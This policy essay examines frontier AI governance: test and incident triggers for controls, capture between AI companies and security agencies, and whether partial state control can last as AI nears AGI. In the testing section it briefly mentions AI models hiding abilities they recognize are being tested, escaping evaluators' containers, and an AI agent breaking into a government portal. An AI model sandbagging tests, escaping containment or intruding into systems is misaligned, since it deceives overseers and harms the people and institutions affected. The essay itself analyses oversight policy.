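The ladder uses three kinds of trigger because each has a different weakness. Compute is a poor predictor of what a model can do, and tests can't be run until the model exists.

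Incidents are harder to dispute than benchmark results. When an OpenAI agent broke into Medicare's statistics portal, the break-in itself showed that the agent was capable of it. But an incident reveals a capability only after at least some of the harm is done, and OpenAI took weeks to discover that one. A law that relied on incidents alone would also give companies a reason not to look for them.

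It makes sense to use compute to decide which models to test, and test results to decide which powers apply. An incident should be able to override a reassuring test result, because if a model escapes from a container that evaluators thought would hold it, they were wrong about either the model or the container.

### How often tests miss

An ideal test for the biological threshold would give ordinary people a laboratory and the model, then see whether they could make and release a weapon. Nobody can run that test, so the Carnegie Endowment describes substitutes that range from laboratory work with harmless organisms to written questions. Most tests in 2024 were deliberately easier than the real task. A model that failed them was probably safe, but passing them was only weak evidence that a model was dangerous. Such tests stop being useful as models improve and start to pass them. In February,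 Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that showing a model had not reached its research threshold was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like.

Several tests are better than one if their errors are independent. Suppose each test misses a real crossing 20 percent of the time. The chance that three all miss it is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8 percent.

If all three tests share the same weakness, the chance that they all miss a crossing stays near 20 percent. In an intermediate case, a shared weakness causes every test to miss 15 percent of crossings, and each test's other misses are independent. All three then miss about 15 percent of the time, so the two extra tests lower the miss rate by only about 5 percentage points.

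Different evaluators often share the same weaknesses. They may all prompt the model badly or lack a tool that real users have. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had omitted basic techniques, such as letting a model reason step by step or make several attempts and keep the best. A model that recognizes a test and hides its ability could mislead every evaluator. Three firms running similar questions through the same company interface therefore provide little more evidence than one firm would.

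False alarms matter too. The next table assumes three independent tests that each miss 20 percent of real crossings and wrongly flag 10 percent of models that have not crossed.

| Rule for acting | Misses a real crossing | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Any one test is positive | 0.8% | 27.1% |
| At least two are positive | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| All three are positive | 48.8% | 0.1% |

A single positive result could therefore be enough to require better security, which is useful even if the result is a false alarm. Stopping a training run should take more evidence, unless the possible harm is so large that a one in ten chance of missing it is unacceptable.

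### Sudden improvements

Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.2 gave expert teams 16 hours to work on difficult scientific problems with the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how new its ideas were. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the model had not reached the novel weapons threshold, but he wanted to know what score would have changed the company's mind and doubted that the method would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance.

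His doubt seems justified. The model's poor judgment currently holds these teams back, but better tools or a different division of work could get around that. The next model might then be far more useful for making weapons even if its scores rose only slightly. A model already on sale could become more useful in the same way, so evaluators should retest old models whenever users discover a much better way to run them.

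*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes, as a partial remedy, that companies commit in advance to intermediate levels. When there is only a final threshold, any missing skill is a reason to say that the model has not crossed it. Intermediate levels would make partial evidence count toward stronger precautions, and anyone who wanted to wait would have to justify waiting. This would help with gradual progress, but a sudden jump could still skip several levels. Karnofsky proposed addressing this with a buffer, so that protections start when tests suggest a model is getting close to the threshold. Anthropic dropped its own numerical buffer in 2024 because it could not predict how large the buffer needed to be.

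### Secret thresholds

A classified schedule of thresholds loses much of the value of if-then commitments, because a company cannot prepare for a threshold it isn't allowed to know. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the government's standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes.

Its solution is to bring in federally funded research centers such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money. These centers could find technical errors, but they would be a less reliable check on political abuse, because the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, would choose them and already employs them under contract.

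The government could keep the test questions and passing scores secret but publicly describe the ability that worries it, such as breaking into a well-defended network without human help, and the powers it would gain if a model had that ability.

### Stepping down

Controls sometimes loosen. Anthropic's filters had been switching Fable 5 users to a weaker model when they asked harmless questions about biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that cut these switches by about 85 percent in Anthropic's tests. This kind of relaxation is the easiest to defend because the company kept the threshold and made the protection more precise.

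Other changes are harder to judge. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days late, then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, saying the shorter interval had led to rushed work. In May 2025 it stopped requiring one of its security levels to protect against sophisticated insiders. Both decisions may have been right, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company relaxed a rule because it was unnecessary or because it was inconvenient.

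The Nuclear Regulatory Commission cut its routine inspections only after collecting 25 years of safety data. After the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Fable 5, the government had more influence over Anthropic than it did before the controls, because the company had made promises about future models.

Officials have good reason to be slow to relax controls. If they relax a rule too early and someone gets hurt, they will be blamed, but few people will notice the medicine or software that a needless restriction delayed. Powers should therefore end automatically unless officials show that the powers are still needed. Even that may not be enough, since Congress has repeatedly extended the temporary parts of the Defense Production Act.

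A schedule with fixed thresholds also tends to cover more developers as ordinary models improve. An ability that only one company has this year may be common in two years, which would put every developer on the security step. If anyone can download an equally capable model, guarding one company's weights achieves little, and officials should drop that requirement. The danger may still be greater than ever, though. For biological weapons, officials would have to shift their effort to other safeguards, such as checking who orders synthetic DNA.

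## How AI companies and security agencies can capture each other

A schedule of thresholds protects the public only if the officials who apply it are trying to. When they aren't, the problem is usually called capture. A public body can come to serve the interests of the companies it oversees, or officials can use a company for their own private or political ends. Soft nationalization creates opportunities for both because it puts a few officials and a few companies in constant contact, mostly out of public view.

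### Stigler's theory and a stricter test

The classic account of regulatory capture is the economist George Stigler's "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), which argues that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A government can pay them subsidies, keep out newcomers, hold back competing products and support prices. The public rarely resists, because the gains are concentrated and the losses are spread thinly. Suppose a licensing rule brings five AI companies an extra $1 billion a year, paid by 250 million customers. Each company gains $200 million, enough to fund a large lobbying office. Each customer loses only $4, so hardly any of them will study the rule.

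Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a stricter test. Regulation must move consistently or repeatedly away from the public interest and toward the industry's, and the industry must have brought this about through its own intent and action (definition quoted in full in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*). A weak rule doesn't prove capture by itself, because the officials who wrote it may have sincerely believed in light regulation or lacked the money to enforce anything tougher. They also conclude that capture is a matter of degree, so an agency can give way to industry on one issue and resist it on others.

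The test requires some idea of the public interest. Carpenter suggested in ProMarket looking to the statutes Congress has passed, but that hardly works for frontier AI, because Congress has passed no general law on it. The nearest substitute is the executive order of June 2, 2026, which the president can rewrite at any time. Accusations of capture are therefore easy to make about AI policy and hard to prove. The forum post *Reverse regulatory capture* describes how an industry can itself complain of capture to defeat regulation it dislikes.

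By a similar test, officials have captured a company if they have pressured it into serving ends other than the public's. Making a company repair a dangerous model would not count.

### Studies of corporate influence

The earliest detailed evidence on AI comes from *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, for which Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with policy experts in January and February 2024. None of the experts worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. In 15 interviews, the experts described agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems and solutions officials discuss. Lobbying and other advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence over academic research in 10, and selective disclosure of information in nine. A former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to argue about technical details, where officials are bound to lose, and compared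 this to debating the military about its own statistics.

Most of the experts in Wei and colleagues' study feared weak rules or none at all, whereas Stigler's theory suggests that companies would seek strict rules that keep out competitors. Only three discussed the use of regulation to affect competition. Most did not think US policy on general-purpose AI had been captured, though many were uneasy about the industry's influence. The study is a good guide to how companies seek influence, but it can't show how often they succeed, because the experts weren't chosen at random and the US had no rules on such models to enforce at the time.

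Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, counted 249 instances of what they call capture mechanisms in 100 news articles. Their 27 mechanisms include breaking existing laws and exaggerating what AI can do, as well as lobbying and bribery. Few of these would pass Carpenter and Moss's test without evidence that a policy had changed. A quarter of the articles came from a collection the researchers had assembled on capture. Two people labeled each article, and their labels matched exactly for only 21 of the 100 before they discussed them. The researchers say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs.

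By contrast, a third study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026), found little support for the idea that public comments alone let companies capture regulators. It examined 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Businesses cited less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and legal sources. If companies were overwhelming officials with technical material, their comments should have contained the most evidence. The study did not examine whether the comments changed any rules, and public comments are the most open way to influence an agency. The White House's review framework for frontier models did not go through public comment.

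Other interests may also pose a risk of capture. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that large technology companies have rarely lobbied for regulatory barriers against competitors in recent decades. It predicts that professions and industries threatened by AI, such as education, health care, law and the media, will put pressure on a central AI regulator.

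### The revolving door

The revolving door is the movement of people between an industry and the government that oversees it. Paul Nakasone joined OpenAI's board within months of retiring as NSA director. In August 2025 Anthropic set up a national security advisory council whose members included Patrick Shanahan, a former acting defense secretary, and David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA.

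Wei and colleagues describe two earlier cases. Cédric O, a former French minister who had criticized the technology industry, became a co-founder of the AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements. A top aide to Senator Chuck Schumer went to work for Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at the senator's first forum on AI. Birhane and colleagues found ten revolving-door cases in the articles they studied, six of them American. In four of the ten, an official still had a stake in a company while in public office.

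In June 2025, the US Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief who was advising Thinking Machines Lab. Their unit, Detachment 201, advises the Army on technology. The executives kept their civilian jobs and were to serve about 120 hours a year. The Army said it would keep them away from decisions that could benefit their employers.

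Three days after the ceremony, the Pentagon announced a contract with OpenAI worth up to $200 million. Anthropic, which had nobody in the detachment, received an agreement with the same maximum value a month later, as did Google and xAI, so the timing of OpenAI's contract is weak evidence of favoritism. The commissions gave four executives unusual access to the Army's leaders, but no public evidence shows that this access changed a purchase or a rule.

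Officials may be influenced more by the jobs they hope to get than by the jobs they have held. Even without an improper deal, an NSA analyst who hopes to work for an AI company may avoid making enemies at one of the few that could hire her. One expert told Wei and colleagues that once regulation arrived, the movement of staff between government and AI companies could approach the scale seen in the defense industry. But support from former officials does not guarantee a company good treatment. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic about six months after two of them, Shanahan and Cohen, joined the company's council.

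### Expertise, drafts and dependence

Officials who know little about a technology ask the people who build it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that the dominant companies supplying this expertise have their own interests in the outcome. A company's engineer can answer every question truthfully and still influence the result by explaining which risks are serious, which tests are practical and how much delay a fix would require. CAISI is especially exposed to this influence because its budget is only $10 million.

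Companies also draft legislation, and lawmakers received Anthropic's draft bill before the public knew it existed. Offering a draft is ordinary lobbying, however, and Congress has not enacted this one. To show capture, one would have to trace a company's wording into a law and show that it weakened protections lawmakers would otherwise have adopted.

Dependence on the models themselves could have a similar effect. If the NSA relied on one company's model for hacking operations, the agency's director might hesitate to anger that company by designating its next version as a covered frontier model. The evidence so far does not support this fear, since the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic even though it thought it needed up to six months to replace Claude. The dependence would be stronger if only one company had a suitable model.

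### The secret framework and Protect Democracy's lawsuit

The White House showed its framework to selected companies in August 2026. *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026) reports that smaller and open-source developers were largely left out. More than 25 organizations from the left and right then asked the White House to publish the framework, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). The group, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, argued that secrecy strengthens the largest labs.

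A developer that has read the rules can plan its testing, staffing and launch date around them, while one that hasn't may learn of a requirement when its model is nearly finished. A security firm chosen as a trusted partner could find and fix weaknesses in its customers' systems weeks before a competitor got access to the model, and the competitor couldn't find out why officials hadn't chosen it.

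On August 7, the nonprofit Protect Democracy filed Freedom of Information Act requests for the rules with four federal offices, and on September 1 it sued them. In its *Complaint* (2026), the group seeks the framework's text, its legal basis, the names of participants and the criteria for granting access, but not the classified benchmarks. It also seeks information about GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the White House launched in July without naming the companies taking part. Protect Democracy argues that the public cannot tell whether officials grant early access on merit or as a favor.

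On October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, which total 60 pages. It did so despite an agreement struck in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The table follows the description of the government's index in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

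| Records | Pages | Date in 2026 | Main grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The framework | 7 | July 31 | National security, a cybersecurity law, internal deliberations |
| A draft executive order with discussion of legal authority | 7 | May 24 | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI labs which partners officials had cleared | 46 | June 25 to September 17 | National security, a cybersecurity law, confidential business information |

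The first row is odd because FOIA's national security exemption covers only properly classified information, yet a White House official had described the framework as unclassified in August. Officials may have classified it later, which the rules allow in some circumstances, or the document may contain sensitive passages. Either way, a court could ask why they cannot release the rest.

Even without their contents, the messages show that in mid-September, two months after OpenAI had opened GPT-5.6 to the public, officials were still telling labs which customers could have early access. There is a fair reason to hide some of the customers' names, since a hospital or power company with a powerful hacking model would be an attractive target, but it doesn't justify hiding the criteria for choosing customers.

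This evidence shows unequal access to the rules, which makes favoritism possible, but it does not establish capture. Outsiders cannot compare the draft that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI saw with the final version to check whether their comments weakened it. A captured regulator is also unlikely to have treated Anthropic and OpenAI as the government did in June. Protect Democracy's suit could produce the evidence needed to judge, but Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal by early November.

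### How officials can bend companies

A company that wants to sell to the government, release its next model and keep its foreign staff needs the goodwill of several officials. These officials can hint that one decision may go against the company unless it does what they want on another matter, and they don't have to put the hint in writing.

The best-documented case is the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. Judge Lin's finding of retaliation would meet the test's requirement of improper ends, although the D.C. Circuit, ruling under a different law, accepted the Pentagon's reasons. Officials failed to capture Anthropic, which refused to drop its two remaining restrictions, but they may have discouraged its competitors from resisting. OpenAI's cooperation over GPT-5.6 is harder to classify, because any changes that made the model safer served the public.

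Officials could also use safety reviews to help them spy. An agency that receives a model 30 days early to check for dangers can also use it to find software flaws in foreign networks. It can then tell the software's maker about a flaw or keep it for spying. GOLD EAGLE raises the same issue because it collects reports of vulnerabilities from many companies. The government's index lists no record of the terms on which the companies take part, so the public doesn't know whether intelligence agencies are allowed to exploit what they report. There is no public evidence that the agencies have done so.

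NIST, which houses CAISI, set a troubling precedent when it relied on the NSA for help with an encryption standard. The NSA had better cryptographers, but it also had a reason to want weaker cryptography. The standard, published in 2006, included Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating the random numbers used in encryption. The NSA had supplied certain constants in the method, and two Microsoft researchers showed in 2007 that whoever chose them could have kept a secret key to predict its output. After documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 strengthened suspicions that the NSA had done this, NIST told people to stop using the method and later withdrew it. An outside committee advised NIST to seek the NSA's advice but be able to reject it.

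### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor caused software called MCAS to push the airplane's nose down repeatedly. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft in 2017 with extensive help from Boeing's own employees.

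The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it lets manufacturers choose employees to approve parts of a design on the government's behalf. Boeing had about 1,500 people in this program, and the FAA office overseeing them had about 45. The employees owed a duty to the FAA, but Boeing paid them and managed their careers. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure.

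Boeing also had a financial reason to play down MCAS. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per airplane if pilots needed simulator training before flying the MAX. During development, Boeing made the software much more powerful and extended it to low speeds, but the FAA group that decided on pilot training did not learn of this in time. Boeing also did not tell the FAA that in a 2012 simulator test, one of its pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, a delay he considered catastrophic.

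In October 2019 a panel of American and foreign aviation authorities concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it properly, and found signs of undue pressure on Boeing's delegated employees. In January 2020 a committee appointed by the transportation secretary found the delegation system sound but in need of improvement. That September the Democratic majority of the House Transportation Committee blamed conflicts of interest in the delegation program, concealment by Boeing and "grossly insufficient" oversight by the FAA. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2021 that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments until after the first crash.

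Some of this was deception rather than capture. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, although a jury later acquitted one of them of fraud. Other findings come much closer to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. The House investigators described cases in which FAA managers had overruled their own experts after Boeing objected, including one about protecting the MAX's rudder cables from flying engine debris. In 2018 Boeing also lobbied successfully for a law that made it harder for the FAA to take back delegated work, but the law came too late to affect the MAX's certification.

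AI regulators would face the same shortage of staff and would probably delegate too. The company-paid evaluators in Anthropic's draft bill would have a conflict of interest like that of Boeing's employees. Even a careful evaluator could repeat the FAA's mistake by approving an early version of a model before the company gives it new tools or changes its safeguards. In December 2020, Congress responded to the crashes with a law that requires the FAA to approve each employee who acts on its behalf and penalizes supervisors who interfere with those employees. An AI law could include both rules and also require companies to report any change that might undermine an earlier approval.

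### Which remedies would help

Publishing the rules would take little effort and would do the most to reduce favoritism in the current reviews. The White House could release the procedures and the criteria for trusted partners without naming every partner. The Center for American Progress also wants mandatory disclosure whenever an administration restricts a model, whichever legal power it uses. Officials should also have to record every request to delay or limit a release, with their reasons, because published rules would not stop an official from making a threat by telephone. Wei's interviewees were mostly skeptical that transparency alone would do much to curb corporate influence.

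Cooling-off periods restrict what officials can do after they leave government. Federal law bars senior officials from lobbying their former department for a year, but generally lets them join a company immediately and advise it behind the scenes. Senior bank examiners face a stricter rule that bars them, for a year after they leave, from working for a bank they recently examined. The same rule could apply to AI inspectors, though it would make them harder to recruit. A researcher who could earn $1 million a year would lose more during a one-year ban than she had earned in two years at the government's normal maximum salary. Paying inspectors during the ban would help, and the expense would be smaller than the harm from a weak inspection of a dangerous model.

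Rotating inspectors can limit the friendships they form with company staff, but it doesn't address financial influence. The NRC moves its resident inspectors after seven years. An AI inspector might need to move after two or three, because a few companies employ so many of the people she would deal with. Each move loses some knowledge of a company's systems. Rotation would also have done little about the problems with the Boeing 737 MAX, since the engineers with delegated authority worked for Boeing throughout.

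Pooled funding, such as the shared fund in Anthropic's June framework, would free evaluators from dependence on any one client but not on the industry. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a bank regulator funded by fees from the institutions it supervised, got 12 to 15 percent of its revenue from Washington Mutual in the years before the bank failed in 2008. With only five frontier companies, each would supply 20 percent of an agency's revenue if they paid equal fees. Congress could reduce this dependence by setting the fees in law and guaranteeing the agency's budget if a company refused to pay or left the market.

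Courts are the best protection for a company that officials want to punish. Lawsuits also uncover evidence, such as Anthropic's emails with the Pentagon, which the public might otherwise never have seen. But a company has to be willing to sue a customer and regulator it will soon need again, and a court may defer to claims about national security, as the D.C. Circuit did. Courts are less useful when officials and a company are both satisfied with their relationship. Outsiders who suspect a favorable deal often cannot show that it harmed them personally, which federal courts normally require. FOIA is an exception, because anyone who has requested a record can sue for it.

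An inspector general, an internal watchdog who can demand an agency's documents, can investigate without waiting for a lawsuit. The Transportation Department's inspector general reconstructed much of what the FAA had known about the 737 MAX, but only after 346 people had died. For AI, inspectors general could regularly review a sample of release decisions, including those the company welcomed. But their independence is not secure. In January 2025 President Trump fired about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. A federal judge later ruled the firings unlawful but did not reinstate those who had sued.

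The most important remedy for the security agencies is to split their authority. Congress did this with nuclear power in 1974, when it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission because the agency was both promoting reactors and regulating them. At present the NSA's director decides which AI models are covered, while other parts of the agency would be obvious customers for them. A split would give decisions about a model to a body that neither buys it nor uses it for spying. The NSA could still advise on cyber threats, and a separate rule could forbid it to use models or software flaws it received for safety testing in its own operations. A split would make it harder for one official to allow a model's release in exchange for a favor, but it would help much less if the president could dismiss the heads of both bodies for refusing.

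## Whether partial control can last as AI approaches AGI

Better rules and well-paid inspectors would help officials oversee private AI companies, but the arrangement might still not last. A government might decide that it can no longer leave such powerful systems to their owners, and take them over. Or the companies might escape control while still licensed and inspected, because officials could not see their most important work, or could not see it in time.

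### When a takeover would pay

The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let S be the strategic value of a company's AI to the state. Let d be the share of that value the state loses because it does not own the company, for example when the company refuses military work or fails to stop a theft. Let K be the cost of a takeover, including compensation, lawsuits, lost time and departing researchers. The state leaves the company in private hands while

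d × S < K

Suppose d = 0.1 and K = 100. If a company's AI is worth 200, the state loses 20 by leaving the company private, which is less than the takeover cost of 100, so a takeover isn't worthwhile. The loss equals the cost when S = 1,000. If guaranteed access and better security cut d in half, that limit doubles to 2,000.

That may not delay a takeover for long. If S doubled every year, halving d would delay it by one year, and the government would have to halve d again to delay it by another. K can also change.

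| Situation | d | K | Takeover pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.1 | 100 | S = 1,000 |
| The state gets better access and security | 0.05 | 100 | S = 2,000 |
| A war or disaster makes seizure popular | 0.1 | 40 | S = 400 |
| AI replaces most of the researchers | 0.1 | 55 | S = 550 |

The last row is specific to AGI. Suppose that 60 of the 100 units in K come from losing researchers who would quit if the government took over. If AI did most of the research, losing them might account for only 15 units, and K would fall to 55. The government would then lose less by taking over, just as the company became more valuable.

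Compensation has the opposite effect, because a more valuable company costs more to buy. If K were always 15 percent of S, a d of 0.1 would never justify a takeover, however large S became. But the state would collect the company's profits afterwards, so the purchase price overstates the real cost.

Officials don't calculate like this, and they don't all follow the same policy. In 2026 the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic while the company's engineers were working inside the NSA, according to The Cairo Review.

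### Railroads, telephones and nuclear power

The United States has taken control of large private industries before. When it entered the First World War in April 1917, the railroads set up a board to coordinate traffic voluntarily. Government agencies then marked so much freight as urgent that the railroads could no longer tell what to move first, and loaded cars piled up near the eastern ports. In December, President Woodrow Wilson took control of the railroads under a 1916 law that allowed this in wartime. Shareholders kept their shares and received rent based on earlier earnings, while the government ran the lines as a single system.

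The government returned the railroads to their owners on March 1, 1920, after losing more than $1 billion on them. The rail unions had wanted the government to buy the railroads outright. Congress instead strengthened the railroads' regulator, the Interstate Commerce Commission, so the takeover ended in stricter partial control than before the war.

In July 1918, Congress let President Wilson take over the telephone and telegraph companies during a dispute that threatened to cause a telegraph strike. The Post Office took charge on August 1. Postmaster General Albert Burleson had long wanted public ownership, but he left AT&T's managers to run the telephone network and approved higher charges that customers resented. The companies got their networks back a year later.

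The railroads fit the model fairly well. War made rail transport far more valuable to the state, competing private lines wasted some of that value, and the 1916 law made a takeover easier. The telephone network fits less well because it was not breaking down. It seems to have been enough that a takeover was legal and fairly cheap. A model this loose could explain almost any outcome in hindsight, so these cases support it only weakly.

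With nuclear power, the US government moved from ownership toward licensing private companies. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, it owned all the material that could fuel a reactor or a bomb, which kept private companies out of the business. By 1954 the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons, so the monopoly protected fewer secrets, and American officials wanted private money to build power plants. A new act that year let companies own reactors under federal licenses. The government remained the sole owner of nuclear fuel until 1964 and still controls nuclear weapons.

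That kind of opening is harder with AI. A power reactor and a bomb are different objects, but a model that can repair a hospital's software may also be able to attack it. Even Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, which are meant for different users, share an underlying model.

The railroads and telephones also lost much of their military value when the war ended, which made it easier to give them back. Few people expect AI's strategic value to fall after AGI arrives. A government that took over an AI company might keep control of it much longer, as the US government has with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

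### When evasion would pay

A company's decision to comply can be modeled in a similar way. The company follows a rule while

G < p × F

where G is its gain from evading the rule, p is the probability that officials find out, and F is the penalty. Suppose a company could gain $100 million by secretly using a new model for a month before a required review. If officials had a one in four chance of discovering this, the penalty would have to exceed $400 million to deter the company. Now suppose the model does so much research that the extra month is worth $1 billion. A $400 million penalty would not be enough even if officials were certain to find out.

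Automation could also make evasion harder to detect. When AI agents do most of the work, fewer employees know what the newest model is doing, so fewer can tell an inspector. Business partners might notice some violations. The Cairo Review suggests that cloud providers may become "quasi-regulators", since Amazon reportedly warned officials about the bypass of Fable 5's safeguards. Oversight by cloud providers would help less with a company like Google, which owns its data centers.

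A penalty deters a company only if the government can tolerate the consequences of imposing it. Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that a government with one capable supplier would have no leverage over it. He interprets the Pentagon's deal with OpenAI, made right after the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, as a deliberate strategy to keep several suppliers competing. The timing might only mean that OpenAI was ready to sign, but his general point about leverage is sound.

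If automated research put one company a year ahead of the others, officials would hesitate to suspend its model because the armed forces would also lose their best system. Officials would also have a stronger reason to seize the company. Both escape from government control and takeover are therefore more likely with one clear leader than with several closely matched companies.

Even if American AI companies cannot escape government control, their customers can avoid it by using models from other countries. The Cairo Review warns that if Washington can cut off access to American models through an opaque process, foreign governments and businesses will have a reason to switch to open-weight Chinese models.

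### Reviews when research speeds up

If automated research made AI progress four times faster, as much progress would happen during a 30-day review as previously happened in four months. The table applies the same arithmetic to other periods. The 120-day period comes from *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), which reported in October on the new White House task force led by Jay Clayton.

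| Procedure | Length | Progress spanned at double speed | Progress spanned at four times the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access under the June executive order | 30 days | 2 months | 4 months |
| Provisional order under the FRONTIER Act | 45 days | 3 months | 6 months |
| Final order under the FRONTIER Act | 90 days | 6 months | 12 months |
| The task force's clock | 120 days | 8 months | 16 months |

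The middle column may already describe Anthropic, if METR's main estimate is right. If progress were four times as fast as before, an 11-week study like METR's would span what used to be about ten months of progress, and its findings could be out of date when published.

As AI progress speeds up, officials reviewing a model may approve it after the company's own staff have moved on to a much stronger one. Waiting for approval also hurts the company more, so it has more to gain from evading the review.

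Officials could shorten the review, but they would have to finish it in seven and a half days for it to span only one month of progress at the old pace. Evaluators might finish software tests in a week if they used AI too, but laboratory work with living organisms and a fair hearing would both take longer. Evaluators who relied on the companies' own models would also need a way to check that those models were reporting honestly.

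A better approach would spread the review over all of training, with inspectors and evaluators following each model from the start. Congress could also bar a company from starting its next large training run until officials had finished reviewing the last one. Officials would then set the pace of American AI development, so their delays would be far more expensive and they would face more pressure to approve models quickly.

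Research may not speed up evenly. Companies still have to build data centers and wait for chips, and some dangerous abilities depend on physical experiments. If algorithmic research became four times faster, a model that can design a pathogen would not necessarily arrive four times sooner.

### The pause in cryptography research

Reports in December 2026 said the NSA had made a new kind of request, asking AI companies to pause a line of research even though no model was about to be released.

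Cryptography protects bank transfers, passwords and private messages by relying on mathematical problems too hard for an attacker to solve. In July 2026, Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which described two attacks that its researchers developed with Mythos Preview, neither of which affected systems in use. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other worked against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind.

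Later findings worried the government more. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

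VandeHei could not tell whether all three companies had agreed to pause. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story citing two anonymous sources, reported that they had. Anthropic had held back since October and Google since November, so the pause was well under way before the public heard of it.

In a joint statement on December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and had promptly told the government (Anthropic, 2026). They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat and did not affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. They had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. But they did not mention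 a pause, and they endorsed the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not keep adversaries from making similar discoveries.

The NSA is considering rules that would go further, according to Geo News. People in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work, and the agency would see important findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. A clearance requirement would be the strictest American restriction on cryptography since the 1990s, when Daniel Bernstein sued over his encryption program.

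No published order required the pause, and US law gives officials no clear power to stop a company's internal research, but the companies appear to have complied anyway. In the model's terms, the government reduced d without incurring any of K. This supports the idea that a state can get much of what it wants from private companies by asking.

But cryptography is an easy case. A company earns little from breaking codes, so it would gain little by defying the NSA. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called encryption "a little bit of special case" because the government's interest in it is so strong. A request to stop automating AI research would threaten the companies' main advantage over each other, so they would have much more reason to refuse or to continue in secret.

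Even this pause set Anthropic back nearly two months, according to one of Reuters' sources, who also said that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Two months is two-thirds of a 90-day lead, although the companies paused only one field of research. The other source said the government might classify the work of some foreign cryptographers, who would then lose access to it. The security expert Christopher Soghoian said "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and thought the effort would fail because foreign companies could do the same research.

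VandeHei also reported that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models", which he did not name, and he likened the NSA's role to a secret regulatory regime. If he is right, the government already has more control over releases than the official account of a voluntary review suggests.

### China's steering of private AI companies

China has guided its AI companies for years without seizing them. The Cairo Review calls this "state steering". Companies must register their models with the authorities and pass cybersecurity reviews. The state also influences them through data rules, government purchasing, partnerships with state-owned firms and access to computing power. It can tell executives what it wants more directly through Communist Party channels.

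With so many tools, Beijing loses little by leaving the companies in private hands, so d is low. K is high because a takeover could drive away the engineers and entrepreneurs who made the companies valuable. Chinese policy documents stress attracting talent, reforming pay and supporting private firms, and a 2025 law reaffirmed private companies' place in the economy. The Cairo Review found no evidence that Chinese AI labs were deeply involved in the country's military industry, whereas American labs supply the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies.

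The essay lists five conditions under which Beijing might consider harder measures:

- a lab becomes strategically indispensable but resists the state's guidance
- a model causes a serious security or political incident
- war or an acute crisis breaks out, for example over Taiwan
- American or allied labs reach a dangerous level of ability while China depends on companies with other priorities
- companies move their computing beyond the state's control, for example to foreign data centers

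The essay predicts that even then, Beijing would begin with tighter licensing, mandatory access and direct instructions, and would seize a company only if these failed.

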